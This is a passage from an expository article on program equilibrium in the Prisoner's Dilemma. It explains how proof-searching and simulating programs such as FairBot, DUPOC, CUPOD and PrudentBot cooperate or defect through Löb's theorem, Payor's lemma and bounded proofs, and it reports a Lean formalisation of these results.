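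The proof has a similar outline to Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then $E$" to prove any $E$. With "provable" in place of "true", line 6 no longer holds automatically. It holds here because the designers wrote the programs to cooperate once they find a proof. Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

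Even so, Critch and colleagues concede that the proof may feel unsatisfying because it is unclear how $\Psi$ relates to the programs. They ask as an open problem whether someone can prove Löb's theorem without $\Psi$, using a proof that refers to itself as a whole: "This is a proof of $E$. So $E$ is provable. So, by assumption, $E$."

### FairBot, which has no budget

The first version set no limit on proof length. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it. A computer couldn't run FairBot, because the search would never end if no proof existed. The paper instead treats FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, so FairBot cooperates if the formula is true and defects if it is false.

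Vladimir Slepnev had already shown in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself. The quickest proof applies Löb's theorem to the single statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't rely on the two players being the same program. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Their definitions give

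$$\vdash\Box A\to B \quad\text{and}\quad \vdash\Box B\to A.$$

A proof of $A\wedge B$ gives a proof of each, so if $A\wedge B$ is provable, then both $A$ and $B$ are true. By Löb's theorem, $\vdash A\wedge B$.

This argument doesn't depend on comparing the two programs' texts, so it works for FairBots written in different programming languages. They can even use different proof systems, as long as they share a core of theorems strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two still cooperate. However, the second FairBot's false axiom can lead it to cooperate with a defector. If its opponent cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, the second FairBot will "prove" that the opponent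 cooperates and will therefore cooperate, while the opponent defects.

It can be hard to see from Löb's derivation why the circular dependence between the programs leads to cooperation rather than defection, since both seem to fit FairBot's definition. Barasz and colleagues give a mechanical method for working out what such programs do, which makes the reason easier to see. It uses Kripke semantics, which here means evaluating each statement at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "provable" means "true at every lower level". Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement counts as provable there. The program's real action is the one it settles on as the levels rise.

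| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| CUPOD without a budget, against itself | D | D | D | D |

FairBot cooperates at level 0 because everything is provable there. Against its copy, it cooperates at level 1 because the copy cooperated at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level. Against DefectBot, it switches to D at level 1 because DefectBot defected at level 0. The program in the last row defects if and only if there is a proof that its opponent defects, so it defects at level 0 and at every level above. In each self-play row, the program takes the action that a proof would trigger.

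Barasz and colleagues see one serious flaw in FairBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3. They designed a second program, PrudentBot, to fix this.

### Proofs that fit the budget

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, and a DUPOC with a budget of $k$ characters can't use a proof of $k+1$ characters. The steps of the derivation also lengthen the proofs they are applied to. Necessitation, for example, turns a proof into a usually longer proof that the first one exists.

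Critch proved a version of the theorem that keeps track of length. Critch and colleagues use a special case of it, which assumes that the time needed to write out and check a proof is proportional to its length. Let $\Box_n\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters, and let $p[k]$ be a statement about a number $k$. Let $f$ be an increasing, computable function that eventually stays above some positive multiple of $\log k$. If for some $k_1$

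$$\vdash \text{for all } k>k_1,\quad \Box_{f(k)}\,p[k]\to p[k],$$

then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that

$$\vdash \text{for all } k>k_2,\quad p[k].$$

The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write $k$. A single proof covers every $k$ above the threshold. To prove $p[k]$ for one particular budget, the system adds a few lines that write out $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits each time. A trillion has only 13 digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the budget.

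For DUPOC, let $p[k]$ be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", and let $f(k)=k$. DUPOC(k) returns C whenever it finds a proof of $p[k]$ of at most $k$ characters, so $\Box_k\,p[k]\to p[k]$ holds for every $k$. The theorem then gives $p[k]$ for all large $k$, so two DUPOCs cooperate. For CUPOD, let $p[k]$ be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". The same argument shows that two CUPODs defect.

Duclaux and colleagues note that two DUPOCs also form a program equilibrium. A designer facing DUPOC could earn 3 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so no other program earns more than the 2 that a copy of DUPOC gets.

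The theorem gives no figure for $k_2$, and Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths as an open problem. Search time is a more obvious obstacle, because a 30-character alphabet allows more than $10^{147}$ texts of just 100 characters, and an alphabetical search may have to try most of them. But the theorem holds for any search order, and if `proof_search` happened to try the proof of mutual cooperation first, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a cleverer search could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

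Their own results assume a proof system with certain efficiency properties, without specifying one. Duclaux and colleagues choose a specific system, count the symbols in its proofs, and prove again that DUPOC cooperates with itself, using Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, but Lean checks every step, so a model's mistake could not make a false proof pass. The researchers proved how the two searches must end rather than running them, which would have taken far too long.

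### Why the kinder rule does worse

With large budgets, two DUPOCs cooperate and get 2 each, while two CUPODs defect and get 0 each. Many readers of Critch and colleagues expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily because it seems kinder. CUPOD defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, so no one ever exploits it.

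Neither program's code mentions payoffs, and swapping the letters C and D in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD. The same swap turns the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate into a proof that two CUPODs defect. A successful search can bring about the outcome it proves, which for CUPOD is defection. CUPOD cooperates only when its search fails, so its cooperation depends on being unable to prove much about its opponent.

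The popular guess is right when budgets are small. No proof of either result fits into ten characters, so two copies of DUPOC(10) defect and two copies of CUPOD(10) cooperate. Raising only the budget far enough reverses both outcomes, and each CUPOD's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

The next table uses outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues prove for large budgets, with the row player's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
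|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **DUPOC** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **CUPOD** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

DUPOC earns at least as much as CUPOD in every column. It even exploits CUPOD when the two play each other, which took much more work to prove than the self-play theorems.

Critch and colleagues think that human institutions could face the same reversal. They imagine two companies whose policies and staff lead each to cooperate once it knows that the other will. After inspecting each other, the companies sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement contains no threats or penalties, but the companies cooperate because both can see that it is true. By the same reasoning, two companies that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection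 may stop once they reveal their inner workings to each other. Critch and colleagues conclude that an institution should become more like DUPOC before it reveals its inner workings.

The advice is sensible, but the theorem supports it only loosely. Its proof requires reasoners that can represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and how much effort they take. Critch and colleagues argue that any sufficiently general reasoner would benefit from these abilities. They don't show that a company's staff reason this way, or that they would accept a circular argument if shown one.

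### Which opponents DUPOC rewards

DUPOC cooperates with many programs besides copies of itself. Critch describes a large class of them with a condition called G-fairness. An agent is G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof within its budget shows that the opponent cooperates with it. The budget grows with the length of the opponent's code, at a rate set by a function $G$, because longer programs generally take more text to reason about. Critch proves that any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other if their basic budgets are large enough and $G$ grows fast enough.

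The condition requires an agent to cooperate in some cases and allows it to cooperate in all others, so CooperateBot is G-fair. CliqueBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though there is a very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. A G-fair agent doesn't have to search for proofs itself, as long as it cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove.

Critch and colleagues call this kind of cooperation legible. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, within $k$ characters, that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose a designer writes a program that would cooperate with DUPOC, but the code is so tangled that no proof of this fits into $k$ characters. DUPOC defects, and the designer gets −1. If the designer tidies the code without changing what it does, DUPOC finds the proof and the designer gets 2. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is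 going to cooperate gains nothing by making that obvious.

DUPOC is less fair than it first appears, because it treats an opponent it can't analyse the same as one that defects. It can't be exploited, but it will exploit a cooperator whose cooperation it can't prove, and it does so more often when its proof-search budget is small.

DUPOC also rewards programs that reward legible cooperation, because it cooperates with G-fair programs. Critch and colleagues suggest that a few DUPOCs in a population might therefore push other programs towards G-fairness, but they leave open under what conditions.

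### Programs that cooperate with some probability

All of these programs are deterministic. To test whether the results depend on this, Critch and colleagues use a probabilistic DUPOC, which has a second parameter $q$. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability $q$, and otherwise it defects.

The bounded theorem applies as before, this time to the statement that the program cooperates with its copy with probability at least $q$. For large $k$, each copy therefore finds its proof and then cooperates with probability $q$. Each fails to cooperate with probability $1-q$, so the chance that at least one of them fails is at most $2(1-q)$, and both cooperate with probability at least

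$$1-2(1-q)=2q-1.$$

If each program cooperates with probability $q$, both cooperate with probability at least $2q-1$, however their sources of randomness are related. This bound is informative only when $q$ is above one half. If the sources are independent, the probability is $q^2$. For $q=0.9$, the bound is 0.8 and the probability under independence is 0.81. For $q=0.5$, they are 0 and 0.25. As $q$ approaches 1, mutual cooperation becomes nearly certain.

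Each copy's average payoff is the same in either case. It gains $3q$ from the other's cooperation and loses $q$ from its own, for a net payoff of $2q$, or 1.8 when $q=0.9$. But the guarantee against exploitation now holds only on average. With independent draws and $q=0.9$, each copy has a 9% chance of cooperating while the other defects.

The programs' actions in this version are random, but each program still has a rigorous proof of a statement about probabilities. It is harder to determine whether two programs could cooperate if they were only fairly confident about each other, and researchers have looked for alternatives to Löb's theorem to answer that question.

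### Payor's lemma

The most studied alternative is due to James Payor. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses it to build a group of programs that cooperate. The lemma is

$$\text{if } \vdash\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x, \text{ then } \vdash x.$$

Let $x$ be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. A second post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, interprets $\Box x\to x$, which means that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it will, as a kind of trustworthiness. The lemma, which has a six-line proof, then has as its premise that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy in this sense.

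1. $\vdash x\to(\Box x\to x)$, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. $\vdash\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$, from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. $\vdash\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$, by assumption.
4. $\vdash\Box x\to x$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\vdash\Box(\Box x\to x)$, from line 4 by necessitation.
6. $\vdash x$, from lines 3 and 5.

Payor's proof uses neither $\Psi$ nor internal necessitation. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof of group cooperation that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Payor's proof is shorter because it requires more of the programs. The lemma is not a stronger result than Löb's theorem, since line 4 is the premise of that theorem, which would give $x$ immediately.

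DUPOC searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates, while a Payor-style program searches for a proof that everyone will cooperate if everyone's cooperation is provable. In Critch's example, three programs may each use a different proof system, and "provable" means provable in all three. Each program cooperates if its own system proves this conditional statement. So if all three systems prove it, all three programs cooperate, and this implication is the premise of Payor's lemma.

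In the discussion under the post, Payor explains that a program works out what its opponent will do by assuming that, whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes. This ends the loop after one step. With two programs, a program that makes this assumption is safe from exploitation. Let $A$ and $B$ now stand for each program's cooperation. If program $A$ cooperates, it has found a proof that $\Box A\to B$. It is provable that $A$ found this proof, so $A$'s cooperation is provable too. $B$'s cooperation is therefore provable, and by soundness $B$ cooperates.

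One commenter noticed that $\Box E\to E$ is also true if $E$ has no proof, so a program that could prove that mutual cooperation has no proof would respond by cooperating. Without budgets this can't happen, because a consistent system can never prove that something is unprovable. With budgets it could, because a system with enough space for long proofs can prove that a statement has no *short* proof. A bounded version therefore needs carefully chosen limits on proof length. Critch sketched one in the discussion, with separate limits for short, medium and long proofs, but said that he hadn't yet worked out the calculations.

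Payor's more basic complaint was that Löb's theorem is a poor model of choosing. He wanted programs that cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, whereas two DUPOCs cooperate because a proof that they will do so happens to exist. His own lemma only partly meets this goal, since programs based on it still act on whatever proof they find.

### Confidence in place of proof

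Demski (2023) points out in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* that Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces proof. Part of the difficulty is distributivity, the rule that a program that accepts $\varphi$ and $\varphi\to\psi$ also accepts $\psi$. If a program gives 90% to both $\varphi$ and $\varphi\to\psi$, it only has to give $\psi$ at least 80%, by the same calculation that gave $2q-1$ above. Line 3 of Löb's derivation needs the rule to hold even when the implication is uncertain. Payor's proof uses the rule only in line 2, where the implication is a tautology and therefore certain, so no confidence is lost.

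Demski proves a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma on this basis. He was not convinced that his assumptions were reasonable, and he had not shown that two of his axioms could be added consistently to an existing theory of self-referential probability. He calls the theorem "only very limited evidence" for his broader conjecture that some form of the lemma holds in many such theories. A later post, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), claimed a proof within one such theory. Its author has since called the post's framing confused but stands by some of the intuitions behind it.

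Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, adds a practical objection to cooperation through Löb's theorem. A small difference in the strength of two programs' proof systems can decide whether they cooperate, even if both designers are confident that both systems are sound. Barasz and colleagues showed that plain FairBots tolerate such differences fairly well, so the objection seems to apply mainly to more elaborate programs such as PrudentBot. Demski finds Payor's lemma much more promising for probabilistic reasoning, but says researchers have yet to formulate a decision procedure based on it.

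## Why it is hard to prove that another program found nothing

Löb's theorem settles a match when a proof of the outcome would lead the programs to produce that outcome. In other matches, a program takes an action only because its search has failed. To predict that action, its opponent has to prove that no proof of a certain length exists, and this can take a longer proof than the opponent's budget allows.

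### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD and both have the same large budget. DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that CUPOD will cooperate, and CUPOD cooperates only if its own proof search fails. CUPOD defects only if it proves that DUPOC will defect, and DUPOC defects only if its own proof search fails. Each program is therefore looking for a proof that the other's search will fail.

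| DUPOC's search | CUPOD's search | Outcome (DUPOC, CUPOD) | Consistent with soundness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | (C,D) | No, because DUPOC has proved that CUPOD cooperates |
| succeeds | fails | (C,C) | Yes |
| fails | succeeds | (D,D) | Yes |
| fails | fails | (D,C) | Yes |

Critch and colleagues conjectured (D,C). In that case both programs are looking for proofs of true statements, and neither finds one within its budget.

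Critch and colleagues rejected an obvious argument for (D,C). The argument is that swapping C and D in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD's code, so the two programs should take opposite actions. That would leave only (C,D) and (D,C), and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so the outcome would have to be (D,C). They rejected this argument because the swap changes the letters in the two programs but not inside the proof checker that both programs use.

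Suppose the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1. Swapping these numbers turns the theorem $0+1=1$ into the falsehood $1+0=0$, so a proof that some program outputs 0 doesn't automatically become a proof that its mirror image outputs 1. The mirrored statement may have another proof, but the search will miss that proof if it is even one character over the length limit.

### A proof system that treats C and D alike

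Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing a proof system in which the swap is harmless. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, $c_C$ and $c_D$, which stand for the two actions, and one axiom about them:

$$(c_C=0 \wedge c_D=1)\ \vee\ (c_C=1 \wedge c_D=0).$$

Under this axiom, one action is 0 and the other is 1, but the axiom doesn't specify which is which. Its mirror image, with $c_C$ and $c_D$ exchanged, is also included.

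Now take any valid proof and exchange the two symbols on every line. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain the symbols, so they stay the same. The new axiom becomes its mirror image, which is also an axiom. The rules of logic work the same way for both symbols, so every step remains valid. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, which the exchange doesn't change. Writing $\mathcal{T}\varphi$ for the statement $\varphi$ with the symbols exchanged, we get, for every budget $k$,

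$$\varphi \text{ has a proof of at most } k \text{ symbols} \iff \mathcal{T}\varphi \text{ has one.}$$

The remaining difficulty is that a statement of arithmetic can refer to a program only through a number that encodes the program's text. Exchanging $c_C$ and $c_D$ doesn't affect an ordinary number, so a statement about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC after the exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name a program and its mirror image using the same number, the smaller of their two codes, and a function that fills in the actions. The function takes the two action symbols in one order in DUPOC's name and in the opposite order in CUPOD's. Exchanging the symbols now turns each name into the other, so "DUPOC plays C against CUPOD" becomes "CUPOD plays D against DUPOC".

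The outcome then follows in five steps.

1. Take any match and swap C and D throughout both programs, including in the statements they try to prove. Each new program searches for the mirrored statement with the same budget, so its search succeeds if and only if the original program's search did.
2. Each new program therefore takes the opposite action from the original.
3. When DUPOC plays CUPOD, the swap turns each program into the other. The new match is the old one with the players listed in reverse order.
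4. CUPOD is the swapped version of DUPOC, so it takes the opposite action from DUPOC. The outcome is (C,D) or (D,C).
5. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so the outcome is (D,C).

DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1 at every budget, whereas raising the budget reverses the outcome when either program plays its own copy. Critch and colleagues had expected a solution to require reasoning about one program's search running out when the other program cannot prove that it does. The mirror argument avoids this by comparing the searches without first establishing how any of them ends. The conclusion that both searches fail comes afterwards.

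Duclaux and colleagues prove the result only for their own proof system. If a system represents the actions by plain 0 and 1, step 1 no longer follows, and the argument can't rule out (C,C) or (D,D). Such a system may well give the same outcome, but this would need a separate proof.

### AntiBot

A successful search produces a proof that another program can use in its own reasoning, but a failed search produces nothing comparable. One way to prove that a search failed is to go through every text of up to $k$ symbols and show that none is a valid proof, but writing out that proof would take far more than $k$ symbols.

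Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that no shortcut works in every case. AntiBot does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

```python
def AntiBot_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) == D"):
        return C
    return D
```

Suppose AntiBot plays a copy of itself. If it found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system can't prove false statements, so AntiBot finds no proof and defects, which makes the statement it was trying to prove true.

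When a search with budget $k$ fails, there isn't always a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the program takes its fallback action. AntiBot is a counterexample. Its fallback action is to defect, but its search checked everything of at most $k$ symbols and found no proof that it defects.

We can prove in a few sentences that AntiBot defects, but a search through every proof of up to a trillion symbols can't find a proof of the same fact. The difference is that our argument assumed the proof system is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't even prove that it is consistent. For any particular $k$, it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, because this is a finite check, but that proof may itself be longer than $k$ symbols.

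### CupodTrollBot and the length of consistency proofs

AntiBot was designed to cause trouble, but the same difficulty arises with a program that never reasons about itself. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise.

When CupodTrollBot plays CUPOD with a large budget, its search succeeds and it defects. CUPOD can use the short proof that the texts match to prove that CupodTrollBot defects, so CUPOD defects too.

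When CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC, its search fails because DUPOC's text is different from CUPOD's, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, in at most $k$ symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of at most $k$ symbols fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If not, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1, so DUPOC would get more if it couldn't prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

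It is easy to prove that the two texts differ, but that doesn't show that CupodTrollBot's search fails. An inconsistent system could also prove that they are the same, and the search would then succeed. DUPOC therefore has to rule out a contradiction among proofs of roughly $k$ symbols.

Let $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ be the statement that no proof of at most $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC finds its proof, a few extra lines turn it into a proof of $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ for an $n$ slightly below $k$. The new proof is longer than $k$ symbols by an amount on the order of $(\log k)^2$. As far as they know, it is an open question whether the system can prove $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ in about $n$ symbols, which they call the *bounded consistency problem*.

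According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long such proofs must be. He proved that they need at least $n^\epsilon$ symbols for some $\epsilon>0$. For one kind of proof system, the lower bound has since risen to roughly $n/(\log n)^2$. For each system of the kind Pudlák considers, some polynomial in $n$ is also an upper bound on the length needed, although the analogy with Gödel's theorem might suggest that the proofs grow faster than any polynomial.

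These bounds don't determine whether $n$ symbols are enough to prove $\mathrm{Con}(n)$. For large $n$, they allow a shortest proof of either $n/2$ or $n^2$ symbols, but DUPOC could use only the shorter one. The upper bound suggests that DUPOC could overcome this problem with a much larger budget than its opponent's. For example, if $n^3$ symbols are enough to prove $\mathrm{Con}(n)$, a DUPOC with a budget somewhat above $k^3$ should be able to prove that a CupodTrollBot with a budget of $k$ cooperates.

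This remedy may fail if the opponent uses a stronger proof system. Pudlák conjectures that when one system is sufficiently weaker than another, the weaker system's proofs of the stronger system's $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ grow faster than any polynomial. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) gives an example in which the stronger system is the weaker one plus the axiom that the weaker one is consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what the conjecture would mean for a sceptic who accepts only weak principles and is deciding whether to look for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic. Any proof she accepted would be much longer than the proofs of contradiction it ruled out. A program in her position would need an enormous budget to predict that an opponent's search will fail and that the opponent will therefore cooperate. Pudlák's conjecture is unlikely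 to be proved soon, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

### PrudentBot needs a stronger system

Unlimited searches run into the same obstacle. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot, which FairBot fails to do. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
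- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. (PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.)

| Opponent | Does PA prove that it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Does PA+1 prove that it defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | D |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | D |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | C |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | C |

The check against DefectBot separates opponents that cooperate with everyone from those that cooperate only in return. Barasz and colleagues prove that some check of this kind is unavoidable. If a program's actions depend only on what it can prove about its opponent, and it achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot, then it has to check how its opponent acts against some third program.

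PA is too weak for the second check. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists amounts to proving that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. PA+1 can therefore prove that FairBot's search fails, because PA proves that DefectBot defects and, being consistent, doesn't also prove that it cooperates.

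If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with its own copy, because PA can't prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. Each further layer of failed searches requires a stronger system. For example, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because a search in PA+1 fails, and Barasz and colleagues prove this in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. They also point out that PrudentBot could use a much stronger system for its second check, which would let it cooperate with more opponents without added risk, because the first check alone protects it from exploitation.

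Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited budgets exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that runs both checks in the same proof system with the same budget. With large budgets, it defects against CooperateBot as intended, but whether it cooperates with DUPOC or with its own copy depends on unsettled questions about consistency proofs. If the necessary proofs are too long, it defects against both, and they defect against it. So no one has shown that it keeps PrudentBot's advantage over DefectBot.

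A natural fix is to give the second check a larger budget, just as Barasz and colleagues gave it a stronger system. The polynomial upper bound on consistency proofs makes this look promising, but we would still need to prove that the two checks work together.

### What the computer has checked

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to analyse the 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy. They determined the outcome of 69 pairings, some for every budget and others only for sufficiently large budgets.

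For each of the remaining nine pairs, Lean confirms one outcome if a certain proof fits within the budget and another if it doesn't. All nine include either DUPOC or CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. When Duclaux and colleagues need a single outcome, they assume that the proof doesn't fit, and they repeat their analysis under the opposite assumption.

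The proof checker Lean can confirm that a theorem about proof length follows from the definition of proof length, but a person still has to judge whether that definition is the right one. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions for readers to inspect, and they rely on an existing Lean library of mathematical logic.

About 96,000 of the 159,000 lines deal with a single step in the bounded version of Löb's theorem, in which the system must be able to confirm its own proofs without using too many symbols. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the number of symbols needed is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough because Löb's argument requires it only for proofs whose length is at most some power of $\log k$.

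The weaker bound is of little use for practical budgets. Even if a proof has only $\log_2 k$ symbols and we ignore constant factors, $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ falls below $k$ only when $k$ is greater than about $10^{32}$. Actual proofs may be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't establish that a budget of a trillion is enough for two DUPOCs to cooperate.

### The ten open problems of 2022

| | Problem posed by Critch and colleagues | Progress by Duclaux and colleagues |
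|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem using a proof that refers to itself | Not addressed |
| 2 | Find when a population containing DUPOCs evolves to reward legible cooperation | Simulations, but no general conditions |
| 3 | DUPOC against CUPOD | Settled for their proof system: (D,C) |
| 4 | Run two DUPOCs on an ordinary computer | Not addressed |
| 5 | CUPOD against CIMCIC | Reduced to questions about consistency proofs |
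| 6 | DUPOC against DIMCID | Settled for large budgets: (D,D) |
| 7 | Extend the bounded Löb theorem to a full logic that tracks proof lengths | Not addressed |
| 8 | Compute the proof lengths needed in any given match | Not addressed |
| 9 | Find a PrudentBot with limited budgets | Constructed, but its cooperation with its own copy is unresolved |
| 10 | Design a program for a game with three actions that aims for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection | Not addressed |

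Problem 6 was easier than it looked. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that DIMCID, with a large budget, defects against every opponent. The statement that DIMCID cooperates with DUPOC is therefore false and has no proof, so DUPOC defects too.

Problem 5 is harder because CUPOD and CIMCIC aren't mirror images. Swapping C and D turns CUPOD into DUPOC, but it turns CIMCIC into DIMDID, which defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects". The mirror argument shows only that CUPOD against CIMCIC has the reverse outcome of DUPOC against DIMDID, which is also unknown.

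Critch and colleagues had already ruled out the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, because CUPOD never exploits anyone. Duclaux and colleagues show which search results would lead to each of the other three outcomes when budgets are large. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both programs cooperate. If CIMCIC's search fails but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects, so CUPOD gets −1. If either search succeeded, the system would again have a proof of its own consistency up to about $k$, in only slightly more than $k$ symbols.

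## Programs that run each other instead of proving things

Running a program is the most direct way to find out what it does. A designer could skip proofs altogether and submit a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. We will call it CopyBot:

```python
def CopyBot(opp):
    return opp(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. When two CopyBots meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns an action. The regress argument was wrong about DUPOC, but it holds for CopyBot because a simulation has to carry out every step.

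Copying does work if the designers move in turn, as Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan (*Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, 2026). Once one designer has submitted CopyBot, the other gets 2 by submitting CooperateBot and 0 by submitting DefectBot. The programs loop only when both designers submit CopyBot.

### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the loop by letting the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent. The result is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

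```python
def GroundedFairBot(opp):
    if random() < epsilon:      # true with probability epsilon
        return C
    return opp(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose two of these programs play each other. Player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's again, and this third run takes the default and returns C. The second run copies that C, and the first run copies it from the second. The same happens in a chain of any length, because the last run returns C and each earlier run copies the result of the next. Both programs therefore always cooperate, although each rarely takes its default.

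Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so a chain contains 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and the chance that a chain has more than 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000. The probability that a chain never ends is zero. The two designers don't have to agree on ε, and one of them can even submit CopyBot, because the other program's default will end the chain.

### The default action decides the outcome

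If the default is D instead of C and the rest of the code stays the same, the last run in every chain returns D, each run above copies it, and both programs always defect. However small ε is, the default determines the outcome of every game between a program and its copy, even if the program takes its default on only one run in a million.

DUPOC and CUPOD differ in the same way. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld stresses that a proof-based program has to try to prove the good outcome. When programs run each other instead, the designer has to make the good action the default.

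If one designer picks C as the default and the other picks D, the outcome depends on which program happens to end the chain. If both programs use the same small ε, each cooperates about half the time, and each player's average payoff is about 1. A designer can make their own default more likely by raising their program's ε. If the program that defaults to C has an ε of 0.02 and the other has 0.01, the cooperation rate rises to about two thirds.

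### How large ε can be

A designer who faces the ε-grounded FairBot (with C as its default) can choose how often to cooperate with it. If the designer's program cooperates with probability $p$, the FairBot cooperates with probability $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the designer gains 3 from the opponent's cooperation and loses 1 from their own, so the expected payoff is

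$$3\big(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)p\big)-p = 3\epsilon+(2-3\epsilon)p.$$

When ε is below 2/3, the designer's expected payoff rises with $p$, so the designer does best by always cooperating, which yields 2. At 2/3, every $p$ yields 2. Above 2/3, DefectBot does better because the FairBot cooperates by default too often for its copying to deter defection. Always cooperating is therefore a best response exactly when ε ≤ 2/3, and two ε-grounded FairBots that satisfy this condition form a program equilibrium.

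Even a clever program can't cooperate when the FairBot runs it and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input both times, the FairBot's code, and can't distinguish the two runs. A program could still keep the game from finishing by looping forever, which would make the FairBot loop as well, so the rules have to exclude that.

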